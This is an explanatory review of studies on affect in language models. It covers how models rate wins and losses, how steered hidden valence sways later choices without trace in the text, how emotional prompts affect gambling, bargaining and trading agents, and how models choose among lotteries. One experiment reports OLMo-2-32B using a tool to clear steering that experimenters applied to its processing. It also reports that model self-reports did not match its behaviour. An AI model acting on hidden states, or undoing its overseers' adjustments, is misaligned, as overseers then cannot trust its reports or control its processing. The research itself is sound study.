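If someone asks a language model how happy it would be to win £10, it will give a number, but that number may have little to do with how the model chooses. The model could base the number on what people write about winning money and make the choice by arithmetic.

People's feelings can help predict their choices. In *Models of Affective Decision Making*, Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) asked 56 volunteers how they felt, or expected to feel, about winning and losing sums between £0.20 and £12, and had them choose between gambles and sure sums for real money. The volunteers' ratings predicted their choices better than the money alone did, even after allowing for each person's attitude to risk and loss. Which feelings matter seems to depend on the situation. In the two experiments in *Time matters*, current feelings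 predicted choices in some circumstances and expected feelings did in others, with large differences between individuals.

### How models rate wins and losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave a version of the same task to nine chat models and one base model, which has only learned to continue text. For each condition, every chat model played 30 simulated participants, which were separate runs with their own sets and orders of questions. The 30 runs therefore measure how consistent one model is rather than how a population varies.

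On a rating trial, the model learned that it would pick one of two shapes at random. The right shape would win it (or lose it) a stated sum, and the other would bring nothing. It then rated how the win or loss would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to the ratings:

rating of winning £x = β × x^ρ

Losses followed a curve of the same form, with a minus sign and their own β and ρ. The scale β is the strength of the feeling about £1, and the exponent ρ measures how feeling grows with the sum. If ρ is 1, winning £10 feels twice as good as winning £5, and if ρ is 0.5, it feels only 1.4 times as good. Among Charpentier and colleagues' volunteers, ρ averaged 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones.

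When the chat models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, the exponents of their fitted curves ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, so the size of the sum barely affected some models' ratings. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve, the rating rises only from about 24 for a win of 20 pence to about 27 for a win of £12.

The human volunteers felt gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of the nine chat models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated small wins about +38 on average and small losses about −10. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more intensely below about £2 and gains more intensely above that. The base model also rated gains more intensely, although it answered an earlier wording of the questions, so chat training is unlikely to be the only cause. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may have learned this pattern from human writing, in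 which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones.

A model that chose by these ratings of feeling would gamble very badly. On Gemini 3 Flash's fitted curves, winning 50 pence rates about +34 and losing £12 rates about −32. Choosing by those ratings, the model would accept a 50–50 bet between the two, even though the bet loses £5.75 on average.

The ratings also varied greatly with the format of the question. Marks and Vollberg tested two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in two other formats. When the prompt included the model's own earlier answers, the exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When the model rated all the outcomes in one list, they rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, making the relationship almost linear. In that condition, most of GPT-5 nano's simulated participants repeated the sum as the rating, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. The ratings straightened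 in the same way in a version about share prices. Part of the curvature might come from the scale, which stops at 50 in each direction, and Marks and Vollberg did not try a wider one. But a symmetrical scale would not make the ratings stronger for gains than for losses.

### Whether the ratings explain the choices

On choice trials, each model picked either a 50:50 gamble or a sure sum. Five of the nine chat models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Gemini 3 Flash was one of the five, so it did not base its choices on its isolated ratings. The other four followed expected value less closely, and GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that had a lower expected value than the sure sum.

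Loss aversion, written λ, is the weight given to a loss relative to an equal gain. Ignoring the curvature of the utility function, someone with a λ of 2 will risk losing £5 on a coin toss only for a chance to win at least £10. Common estimates for people are 2.25 and 1.96. The chat models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and seven of the nine were between 1.03 and 1.19, at which a chance to win £6 would be enough to justify the same £5 risk. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest value, though its choices were too erratic for any of the money-based accounts to fit well.

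The models' ratings therefore favoured gains, while their choices treated gains and losses about equally. This difference does not prove that ratings and choices come from separate evaluations, because a choice always presents two outcomes together, and the ratings mostly stopped favouring gains when the models could compare outcomes.

In a more direct test, Marks and Vollberg predicted each simulated participant's choices from its own rating curve instead of from the amounts of money. They compared the two methods using a score that penalises poor fit and extra adjustable parameters, so lower is better. The test is informative only when the prompt contains the model's earlier ratings, because otherwise the model has no access to them. For GPT-5 nano, the money-based predictions scored much better, at 650 against 1,534 for the rating-based ones.

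Kimi K2.5 was the partial exception. With its earlier answers in view, the feelings account scored 985 and the money account 1,393 (lower is better). But the comparison was biased toward the feelings account, which used a separate rating curve for each of the 30 simulated participants, while the money account used the same settings for all of them. If some runs of Kimi were more cautious with money than others, only the feelings account could reflect it. When Marks and Vollberg fitted the money account to each simulated participant separately, its score improved to 819, despite the penalty for 90 adjustable numbers. It also scored slightly better than the feelings account in the share-price version (771 to 787). Kimi may have used its ratings, but differences in how its runs treated money explain the choices at least as well.

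Kimi also chose worse when the prompt included its earlier answers. Given each choice alone, it took 94% of the gambles with the higher expected value and 10% of those with the lower one. With the history included, it took 74% and 26%. That history contained earlier choices as well as ratings, so Kimi could have been repeating its past choices. But its choices also got worse in the share-price version, where the history contained only ratings and the figures went from 99.9% and 0% to 92% and 4%. The longer prompt may have caused the decline, although GPT-5 nano hardly changed with the same kind of history. If Kimi was using its stated feelings to decide, they made its decisions worse.

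None of these models won or lost anything by their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that people's stated preferences differ systematically from those they show when they face the consequences, and that the same may be true of AI models. In its experiments, twenty models chose tasks that they then had to perform. More capable models had stronger preferences, and those preferences were less often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This makes their choices more meaningful, but it doesn't show whether an affect-like state produced them. To test that, researchers have to change the state and see whether the choices change too.

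### Attaching valence to a meaningless option

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, derived a valence vector for each of seven open models from short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as relief and serenity, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. They subtracted the average for the unpleasant passages from the average for the pleasant ones, and kept the vector weak enough that the model still wrote coherently.

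Each conversation involved two places with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The model received six prompts placing it in each zone and wrote a few sentences about each visit. Berg and Kaiser steered the model's valence up or down during visits to one zone, chosen at random, and did not steer it in the other. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

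The obvious explanation for the model's choice is that it had read its own descriptions. Under negative steering it wrote about oppressive silence and flickering lights, and under positive steering about birdsong and greenery. A reader with no feelings could pick the nicer place from those passages.

But a model keeps more than the words from earlier in a conversation. For every token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in what is called the KV cache, and the model uses them when it processes later tokens. Steering changes the numbers that go into the cache, so two conversations with the same words can have different caches.

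Berg and Kaiser used this to separate two routes from valence to choice. They measured the model's preference with a choice margin:

choice margin = log(probability of the steered zone) − log(probability of the other zone)

To measure the influence of the text, they fed the finished conversation back through the model without steering and recorded the margin. The words written under steering were enough to shift it. They then subtracted this margin from the one obtained with the original, steered cache. The words are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the hidden state. This difference also rose with the strength of the steering.

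In a stricter version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then applied the vector only while the model read back the passages about one zone. The text therefore contained no clues about which zone they had steered, and the hidden effect was about as large as before.

In one conversation, OLMo-2-32B already preferred the zone it had described as warm and homely, with a margin of 1.78, or a probability of about 86%. Full positive steering on the passages about that zone raised the margin to 3.53, or about 97%, so the model picked the same zone both times. If the model had been evenly split, the same shift of 1.75 would have raised the probability from 50% to about 85%. Hidden valence of this strength would therefore determine close choices but seldom overturn a firm preference.

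Valence affected choice by both routes in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Gemma tended to avoid any zone that Berg and Kaiser had steered strongly in either direction, which looks more like a reaction to disturbance than to valence.

Several controls make that explanation unlikely for the other five:

- Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero in OLMo-2-32B.
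- Vectors for indoor against outdoor, large against small, and fast against slow also had smaller effects, although they do carry meaning.
- When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. If steering had only made one name more prominent, the model would have given that name more often in answer to both questions.
- Most models could still repeat their descriptions word for word, so the steering had not scrambled what they remembered about the zones. Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B did worse at this as the steering got stronger.

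Berg and Kaiser also found the effect without a description, in conversations that contained only the statement that the model was in a zone, followed by an empty reply. Steering during these visits still moved the later choice in the expected direction in all seven models, although Gemma also responded strongly to random vectors.

### Where the valence attaches and where the link comes from

A bad state during a visit could affect a later choice because the model keeps some record of its own state, or because it comes to treat the place as bad. To distinguish these, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the conversations so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model during the passages about her. The model's own choice shifted about as much as when the model made the visits itself, with a ratio between the two effects of 0.99 to 1.08 in the three models they tested.

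When the model and Maya had both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits had somewhat more influence than Maya's. But steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, Sam, would choose, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. Sam had never been to either zone and had no reason to prefer one. The model seems to have treated the valence as a property of the place, and so predicted that everyone would share the same preference.

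The link between this valence and choice comes mostly from training. Published versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive training stages show when the link developed. Hidden valence hardly affected choice in the base model and had a small effect after the model had learned to imitate good answers. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The valence vector itself stayed almost the same from the base model onwards, so the model apparently learned during preference training to act on a distinction it already represented.

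### Removing an unpleasant state

In a further experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B control over the steering. They told the model they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without explaining its effect, and had it write two replies under that steering. They then gave it one tool to apply the adjustment to its next reply and another to clear it. Starting in the second of eight rounds, the steering was on unless the model used a tool. They ran 200 conversations per condition.

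| Steering in force | Share of rounds in which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Full negative | about 35% |
| Half negative | about 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random direction | about 7% |

The model did not seek out the positive state to a similar degree. It applied the adjustment to itself at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations after full positive steering and in 10% after no steering. This difference could easily be chance.

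The model's statements about itself were a poor guide to its behavior. In one reply, it said that as an AI it had no personal experiences, which would suggest that it had nothing to clear, but it also called the tool that cleared the negative steering.

This experiment is less tightly controlled than the zone experiment. The model wrote a reply in every round, so the gloomy tone of its own text may have prompted it to reset itself. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that they did not rule this out, and they tested only one model.

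### What would show that the state works as valence

The experiments show that the vector can change choices, but states other than valence can do that too. Williams accepts that the three earlier studies found real internal states but asks whether those states do what valence does, and the evidence is not enough to show that they do.

Valence should motivate a system to seek what feels good and avoid what feels bad. That includes acting on the feeling itself, as people do when they take a painkiller for a headache. One of the three studies, by Ren and colleagues, gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Some models used it more in the kinds of conversations they tended to say made them less happy. But a model that has learned which requests are inappropriate might both end those conversations and report disliking them. Ren and colleagues did not test this possibility by altering the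 internal state.

The removal experiment with OLMo-2-32B fills part of this gap, because Berg and Kaiser altered the state and the model acted to change it back. Williams proposes a stricter "painkiller test". The model gets three buttons whose effects it does not know. One steers valence up, one steers it down and one does nothing. Between presses, the model writes nothing or the experimenter inserts fixed text, so the model cannot infer its state from its own words. If the state works as valence, the model should press the positive button repeatedly, and do so more when it starts from a negative state. OLMo-2-32B removed the negative state but showed little tendency to seek the positive one, and unlike in Williams's test, it could read its own replies throughout.

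Many theorists also think that valence provides a common scale for comparing very different options. Williams considers work by Gilg and colleagues the best evidence for such a scale in a model at the moment of choice. They found an internal direction that tracked how much a model preferred each task, and steering along it could make the model pick a task it would otherwise have avoided. However, removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and the method had no effect in a larger model. Berg and Kaiser's results have the same weakness. They show that adding valence can sway a choice, but testing whether the models rely on it without steering would require removing it.

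A common scale could also work as a teaching signal, so that good and bad outcomes change what the system does next. Han and colleagues trained a small model on a maze with rewarding and punishing squares, and found a direction that separated good endings from bad ones. Steering towards the bad end made the model express doubt about its reasoning on other problems and start again. Williams objects that the direction may only track progress towards a goal, which a chess player can do without feeling much. And since the training procedure changed the model's weights directly, there is no evidence that the model learned anything from this direction.

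Williams adds that a feeling belongs to whoever has it, unlike a belief about someone else's feeling. By this criterion, the Maya and Sam results are evidence against reading hidden valence as the model's own feeling. They suggest it is closer to a judgment that a place is good or bad, which can still distort a decision if it is unfounded.

Bad moods make people and animals interpret ambiguous signs pessimistically, but none of the three studies tested whether models do the same. Williams suggests steering valence while a model interprets ambiguous text that it would otherwise read positively about half the time. If this changed the model's interpretations, it would mean that valence can alter an agent's estimate of how likely a danger is, as well as its readiness to give a warning.

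### How close this comes to a somatic marker

Like the somatic markers Damasio described, hidden valence attaches to a particular option, outlasts the state that produced it, and affects the choice when the option comes up again. It can do all this without leaving any trace in what the model writes. Stated feelings have little in common with these markers. They change with the layout of the question, may only restate the amount of money involved, and have not explained choices better than that amount does.

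The resemblance does not extend to learning, because a marker reflects how earlier choices turned out, whereas Berg and Kaiser assigned valence to a zone at random. The valence therefore carried no information about the zone, and since neither zone had a payoff, the model could not choose well or badly. In the terms used for human emotion, this was incidental affect that became attached to an option. If the effect extends to real decisions, an agent that reads a supplier's file while still in a negative state from an abusive message could rate the supplier lower, and nothing in the conversation would show why. The association would also last only as long as the cache, while Damasio's markers can last for years.

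One of Williams's proposals would test for the missing element, a signal that comes from the outcomes of the model's own choices. A model that has never seen the maze explores it without reward or comment. The experimenter steers valence up after each move to a good square and down after each move to a bad one, then turns the steering off. A model that can learn from valence should keep heading for the good squares, and should switch to the bad ones if the experimenter repeats the training with the signals swapped. Hidden valence outlasts the steering in five models, so this might well work. If it does, the model's score in the maze would show whether the signal helped.

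## Emotional text before a sequential gambling task

Several groups have tested how emotion affects repeated choices by giving models emotional text and then having them play games that show the result of each choice before the next one.

### Anxious text and two slot machines

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, write roughly 100 words about something that made it sad and anxious, something that made it happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. They put these texts in the prompt before an anxiety questionnaire with four answer options. The model's scores averaged 2.53 after the anxious texts, 2.03 after the facts and 1.77 after the happy texts.

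The model then played a two-armed bandit, a game with two slot machines whose average payoffs are unknown at the start. Each game lasted ten pulls, and the model played 200 games after each of nine texts. Coda-Forno and colleagues distinguished exploitation, which means choosing the machine with the better record, from two kinds of exploration. One is choosing more randomly when unsure, and the other is deliberately trying the less familiar machine. GPT-3.5 exploited less and explored more after anxious texts than after happy ones, and it earned about 0.49 points less per pull.

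That comparison does not show that anxious text lowered earnings. The paper reports no significant difference in rewards between the anxious and neutral conditions, but the figures printed beside that statement would make the difference significant. The other results suggest that the statement is right, because happy texts beat neutral ones by 0.45 and anxious ones by 0.49, which leaves a gap of only about 0.04 between neutral and anxious. So happy text raised earnings, while anxious text hardly changed them. Each emotion had only three texts, so a quirk of one text could look like an effect of the emotion.

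Exploring was a poor strategy in this game because one pull of each machine was often enough to find the better one. The difference between the machines' average payoffs was usually larger than the variation in either machine's payoffs. Exploring could help in a game where early results are misleading.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that answers to questions about people were more stereotyped after anxious texts than after happy ones. In a revised version with more models, stronger anxiety was associated with more biased answers in four of the six models that had answered the questionnaire consistently. These answers concern prejudice, so they provide little evidence about risk decisions.

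### An imagined scene before a hundred cards

Ho and colleagues used the longer and harder Iowa Gambling Task. The model first wrote about 100 words describing an imagined scene that would evoke a strong emotion, without naming the emotion. One anger scene was about a friend who lost a job to someone who had contributed nothing. The researchers placed the scene in a conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling. The model then received the rules of the game and played 100 rounds.

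To check the scenes, the researchers had six models write 40 scenes for each of four emotions and then rate their valence and arousal. The ratings roughly matched what was expected for each emotion. Anger became the study's main emotion because its scenes were rated far from neutral and most consistently. The researchers dropped Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-mini, which gave overlapping ratings to anger and sadness, and kept GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Three human readers identified the intended emotion in 95% of a sample of scenes.

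The rating prompt explicitly limited the ratings to the emotion expressed in the text, excluding the rater's own. The check therefore shows that the scenes conveyed anger, but not that writing one put the model into an affect-like state or that any such state lasted into the game.

Each model played as three kinds of agent:

- The Query agent received a list of all its past choices, rewards and penalties before every decision.
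- The ReAct agent wrote a short piece of reasoning before each choice, and this reasoning stayed in the conversation.
- The Reflexion agent kept a short written strategy, which it revised using the last three rounds before choosing again.

Every combination of model, agent and emotion had 18 runs. Models tend to pick certain letters first, so the researchers varied the positions of the good decks. They paired each angry run with a neutral run that had the same payoffs and deck order. The score was the number of cards drawn from good decks minus the number drawn from bad ones, so swapping one bad choice for a good one added two points.

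Without an emotional scene, the Reflexion agents learned at the pace closest to people's. Some of the other agents barely learned, so anger had little learning to disrupt. The Query versions of both Qwen models and of Llama chose slightly worse in rounds 21 to 40 than in the first 20. Qwen2.5-7B as a ReAct agent averaged a score of exactly zero with no variation between runs, and it also broke exactly even, as it would have by choosing the four decks in turn. Larger models play much better. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all beat human players, so effects on these small models may not carry over to stronger ones.

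### No reliable average effect

GPT-oss-20b's learning curves as a Reflexion agent looked much the same over the full game with and without an emotional scene. Ho and colleagues then compared anger with neutral play in all 12 combinations of model and agent, measuring profit and the scores for rounds 1 to 20, rounds 21 to 40, and rounds 1 to 40. Two of the 48 comparisons were statistically significant, both from Qwen3-4B as a ReAct agent. Under anger, it chose worse in the first 20 rounds and made no profit, compared with a neutral profit of 18% of the starting loan. If anger had no effect, 48 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three significant results on average.

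The profits nevertheless mostly moved in one direction. The table gives the change under anger, in percentage points of the starting loan.

| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | +4.7 | +5.6 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.4 | −18.2 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.2 | −0.4 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.2 | −5.3 | −19.6 |

Profit fell in 10 of the 12 combinations, by an average of about six points across all 12. If the combinations were independent and anger had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Because they share models and payoff schedules, they are not fully independent, so this is only weak evidence that anger does some harm, but it is a reason not to treat the result as proof that anger has no effect.

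The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects. With 18 matched runs, an effect must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Wake and colleagues combined human experiments on induced fear and found an average effect of about 0.3, which would take around 90 matched runs to detect. Ho and colleagues calculated that a Reflexion agent would have to change three or four of its 20 choices in a block for the test to detect the change reliably.

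They contrast the null result with findings in people, citing the 2008 study by De Vries and colleagues in which mood changed how quickly players' gains rose. That contrast now looks weaker because the 7,000-person experiment by Dong, Dreber and colleagues also found no detectable effect of incidental emotion on human risk-taking. However, participants in that experiment did not have to learn from repeated outcomes.

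### Anger and early commitment

Anger had clearer effects on how some agents searched. Ho and colleagues counted how many different decks an agent tried in its first ten rounds and expressed the change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the runs. Among Query agents, anger reduced exploration in Qwen3-4B (d = −0.85) and Qwen2.5-7B (d = −0.87) but increased it in the two larger models, GPT-oss-20b (d = 0.33) and Llama (d = 0.56). The ReAct and Reflexion agents showed smaller changes, mostly reductions.

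The researchers also recorded lock-in, the round in which an agent first began choosing the same deck three times in a row. Anger made lock-in about 11 rounds earlier in the Query version of Qwen2.5-7B (d = −1.29, p = 0.0003) and delayed it in the Query version of GPT-oss-20b (d = +0.85). The Qwen2.5-7B result would remain significant after a strict correction for all 72 comparisons of scores, profit, exploration and lock-in. Lock-in is a rough measure of commitment, because an agent choosing at random would begin its first streak of three at about round 19 on average.

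Committing early should lower scores in this game because the bad decks often look better at first. But anger had no significant effect on the score in rounds 21 to 40 for any combination of model and agent. Qwen2.5-7B as a Query agent did commit much earlier, though, and this may well have lowered its score. Its score in those rounds fell from −2.7 to −8.6, which means about three more bad choices out of 20. Based on the reported p-value of 0.108, the data are compatible with anything from about seven more bad choices to about one fewer.

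### Whether anger dulls the response to penalties

The paper's more ambitious claim is that anger makes agents less sensitive to penalties for bad decisions. The evidence is the relationship, in Reflexion agents, between each run's score in the first 20 rounds and its score in the next 20. GPT-oss-20b tended to recover from a bad start in neutral runs, but after an anger scene it was more likely to continue as it had begun. This difference was significant only in that model. Qwen3-4B showed a weak version of it, and Llama carried over a little of its early tendency in both conditions.

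Even in GPT-oss-20b, the result shows persistence, which may not come from a weaker response to penalties. The scores count only which decks an agent chose, not how much it won or lost. An agent might stay with a bad deck because it gives too little weight to penalties or too much to wins, or because it wrote down a rule early and kept following it. The rule-following explanation best fits Ho and colleagues' reading of the transcripts, which found that GPT-oss-20b tended to turn early outcomes into clear rules and stick to them.

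A second analysis estimated what drove the choices of GPT-oss-20b as a Reflexion agent:

probability of choosing a deck ∝ exp(β × average result so far + γ × uncertainty)

uncertainty = 1 / √(number of earlier draws from the deck + 1)

An untried deck has an uncertainty of 1, and a deck with eight earlier draws has an uncertainty of about 0.33. A high β means the agent follows its past results closely, and a high γ means it prefers decks it knows less about. Anger lowered β in rounds 21 to 30, so past results guided the agent less. But the average result combines wins and penalties, so a lower β cannot show that penalties in particular affected the agent less. Anger also seemed to raise γ between rounds 20 and 40, which would make the agent more willing to try unfamiliar decks. This fits poorly with the idea that it got stuck.

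A direct test would give wins and penalties separate weights, or compare how often an agent leaves a deck after losing $250 and after losing $1,250. It would also need new runs, because Ho and colleagues looked for conditional effects of anger only after finding no general one. A pattern found in one model during such a search may be real, but it could also have arisen by chance.

The neutral agents read no scene before playing, so some of the apparent effect of anger might come from having any 100-word story in the prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues controlled for this with factual texts. The anger scene appeared only once, before the first card, and by round 40 a ReAct agent's conversation also contained dozens of results and pieces of reasoning. Nobody measured whether any angry state lasted, so one that faded early would look the same as one that persisted without affecting choices.

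The scene was also incidental, since a friend's unfair dismissal has nothing to do with which deck pays. A person's anger during the game would usually change with the cards. Ho and colleagues suggest adding, removing or weakening emotional memories after particular wins and losses, which would make the induced emotion more like a reaction to the game.

### Bargaining, strategy games and trading

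Few experiments have induced a mood before a bandit task, a simulated market or a balloon game (in which each pump raises both the prize and the chance of losing it). The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of repeated decisions, where the effects are sometimes very large.

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over the prices of 350 real products. Each agent's prompt included an emotion, a short instruction such as to respond firmly, and a direction to show the emotion throughout. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so agents that stayed within their limits could agree at most half the time. Neutral buyers reached a deal in 15.3% of negotiations, happy buyers in 28.9%, fearful buyers in 3.5% and angry buyers in 0.39%.

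Refusing a bad price can be sensible, and fearful buyers got the largest discounts when they reached a deal, averaging 17.4% against 10.1% for happy buyers and 8.6% for neutral ones. But fear and anger still made buyers worse off if we assume that a buyer values each product at exactly its retail price and gains nothing when talks fail. The average gain per negotiation is then about 2.9% of the retail price for happy buyers (a 28.9% deal rate times the 10.1% discount), 1.3% for neutral buyers, 0.6% for fearful buyers and practically nothing for angry ones.

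Deal rates followed a consistent pattern when Luca and colleagues removed the instructions and kept only the emotion's name. Even so, an agent playing an angry customer has an obvious script, which is to walk out. The anger scene in the card game came with no such script, and walking out was not one of the options. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although bargaining also gives emotion more opportunity to affect decisions because there is another party to be angry with.

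Steering avoids the script but has its own problems. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models in seven types of strategic game, some with several turns, such as an auction in which bidders keep raising their offers to avoid losing what they have already bid. The steering changed choices, but often unstably and sometimes in the opposite direction to what human studies suggest. A check on the steering also gave uneven results. When Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time and asked Qwen2.5 models to name their current emotion, anger became the favoured answer in up to 29 of 88 layers, and fear in no more than seven. A weak effect of "fear" on a game could therefore mean that the steering produced little fear.

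Emotion can also give an agent information about someone else. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers experiments in which models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. After each round, the models saw a picture of their opponent's face. Older models cooperated more with opponents who looked pleased by mutual cooperation than with those who looked pleased after exploiting them. Newer reasoning models relied mainly on the opponent's moves and reputation, and used the face more selectively. Responding to the face can be a good decision because it gives a clue to what the opponent will do next.

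The closest evidence on trading comes from prompts that tell agents how to decide, rather than from emotional text. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran 20-round markets in a share with a constant value of 14. Prompts that encouraged agents to chase rising prices made bubbles larger, while prompts that directed them back to the share's underlying value made them smaller. Text at the start can therefore affect a long series of trades when it tells agents how to decide, but it is unknown whether an angry or anxious scene would do the same.

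### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect of zero can mean that emotion changes nothing. Two reasoning models in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) came close to this when they applied explicit rules to cases with and without an emotional story. Excluding replies without a usable answer, the story changed the rate of favourable outcomes by 0.0% in each of nine scenarios.

An unchanged average can also mean that gains and losses cancel. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put an emotional sentence before questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects, and found that average accuracy barely moved. They then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using any one emotion throughout, so the effects on individual questions were predictable enough to exploit. *TEMPER* (2026) instead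 reports that accuracy consistently fell, by 2 to 10 percentage points across 18 models, when the problems themselves were rewritten in emotional language. Zhao and colleagues left the questions intact, which may explain the difference.

In Ho and colleagues' experiment, anger made the Qwen2.5-7B Query agent commit to a streak earlier and the GPT-oss-20b Query agent commit later. These effects seem to cancel out when averaged, which makes anger appear to have little effect on search. But a company that deploys only Qwen2.5-7B gets the earlier commitment, which is a bias if it lowers the long-run payoff, regardless of how GPT-oss-20b reacts. The opposite reactions are still evidence against a general rule that anger makes AI agents reckless.

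Effects can also cancel within a single model. As a Reflexion agent, GPT-oss-20b had almost the same average score over 40 rounds with anger (7.6) as without it (7.7), even though anger seemed to make it persist with whatever it had started. Persistence helps after a lucky start but hurts after an unlucky one. Suppose a calm agent always scores 8 in the second block, while an angry one scores 14 after a lucky start and 2 after an unlucky one. If the two starts are equally common, both agents average 8, but the angry agent does badly half the time, which makes it worse when a bad run can bankrupt the user.

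Comparing averages is not enough to detect this. Runs differ by chance even under identical conditions, so researchers would need to compare each model's angry-neutral gap with the gap between two batches of neutral runs. They would also need to decide in advance which starts count as good or bad, and report how often each agent ends up far below its usual result.

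## Prompted and steered emotion compared on lotteries

In a lottery with stated odds, a model receives every payoff and probability before it chooses. It has nothing to learn from earlier rounds, and we can calculate which option is worth more on average. Lotteries are therefore a cleaner test of induced emotion than card games, as long as we know how the model chooses without the emotion.

### How models choose in a neutral state

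The newest models mostly choose by expected value. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as highly as the gamble. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a lower certainty equivalent means more risk aversion. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29, and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49, which the researchers count as risk neutral. The sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a model that switches to the sure option at 10 would score about 9.5. Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse than the other leading models, and its decisions depended more on what the choice was about. Opus 5.5 was more risk averse still.

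Most of the leading models also gave nearly the same answer however the question was worded, but Opus 5 did not. Its certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens when the researchers added sentences that should make no difference, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. That figure already excludes the most extreme fifth of the variants. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but its figures measure variation, and Opus 5 varied more.) If an emotional sentence moved Opus 5's answer by half a token, that would be weak evidence that emotion affected it, because irrelevant sentences can move it as far.

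Training seems to explain much of the difference between models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, chose much as a perfect maximiser of expected value would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 among the best-known models. Conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their choices depended on the order of the options and on whether the amounts were gains or losses. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference. However, three pairs of gambles is a small sample, and even the reasoning models departed somewhat from expected value when they had to infer the odds from a list of past payoffs.

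Researchers disagree about whether prospect theory also describes these choices. In this account of human choice, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people weigh losses more heavily than gains, distort probabilities and take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found an acceptable fit for five of seven models, but the estimated weight on losses among those five ranged from 0.01 to 4 times the weight on gains. They also forbade the two reasoning models from calculating expected values, which is how such models usually reach a risk-neutral answer. Marks and Vollberg found that prospect theory fitted eight of their nine models best, even though the choices largely tracked expected value. One reason was that most of the models preferred the sure sum when both options had the same expected value. A flexible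 formula can fit a small tendency like this, so a good fit does not show that a model's choices are humanlike.

The best evidence for humanlike choices comes from decisions described in words. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models, two of them reasoning models, scenarios with a safe, a moderate and a risky option. In a championship game, the models chose the safe tactic 89% of the time when the score was tied and the riskiest one 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind. But in a scenario about changing careers, they were more cautious when facing a loss. The effects disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same kind of choice in purely mathematical form.

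Payne's results are compatible with choice by expected value, because all three options were worth the same on average. The championship result may not be a bias, because a coach who wants to win rather than maximise points has good reason to protect a lead and to gamble when far behind. But the results suggest that wording matters more when expected value doesn't determine the choice, so emotion could have more influence on everyday decisions than on lotteries.

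### A formula for the choice

Tak and colleagues compared emotion prompts with steering, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. They described its choices with this rule:

P(gamble) = σ(τΔU + b)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

ΔU is how much more the gamble is worth to the model than the sure sum. The number τ measures how strongly the model responds to that difference, and b is the model's lean towards gambling whatever the payoffs, or away from it if b is negative. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

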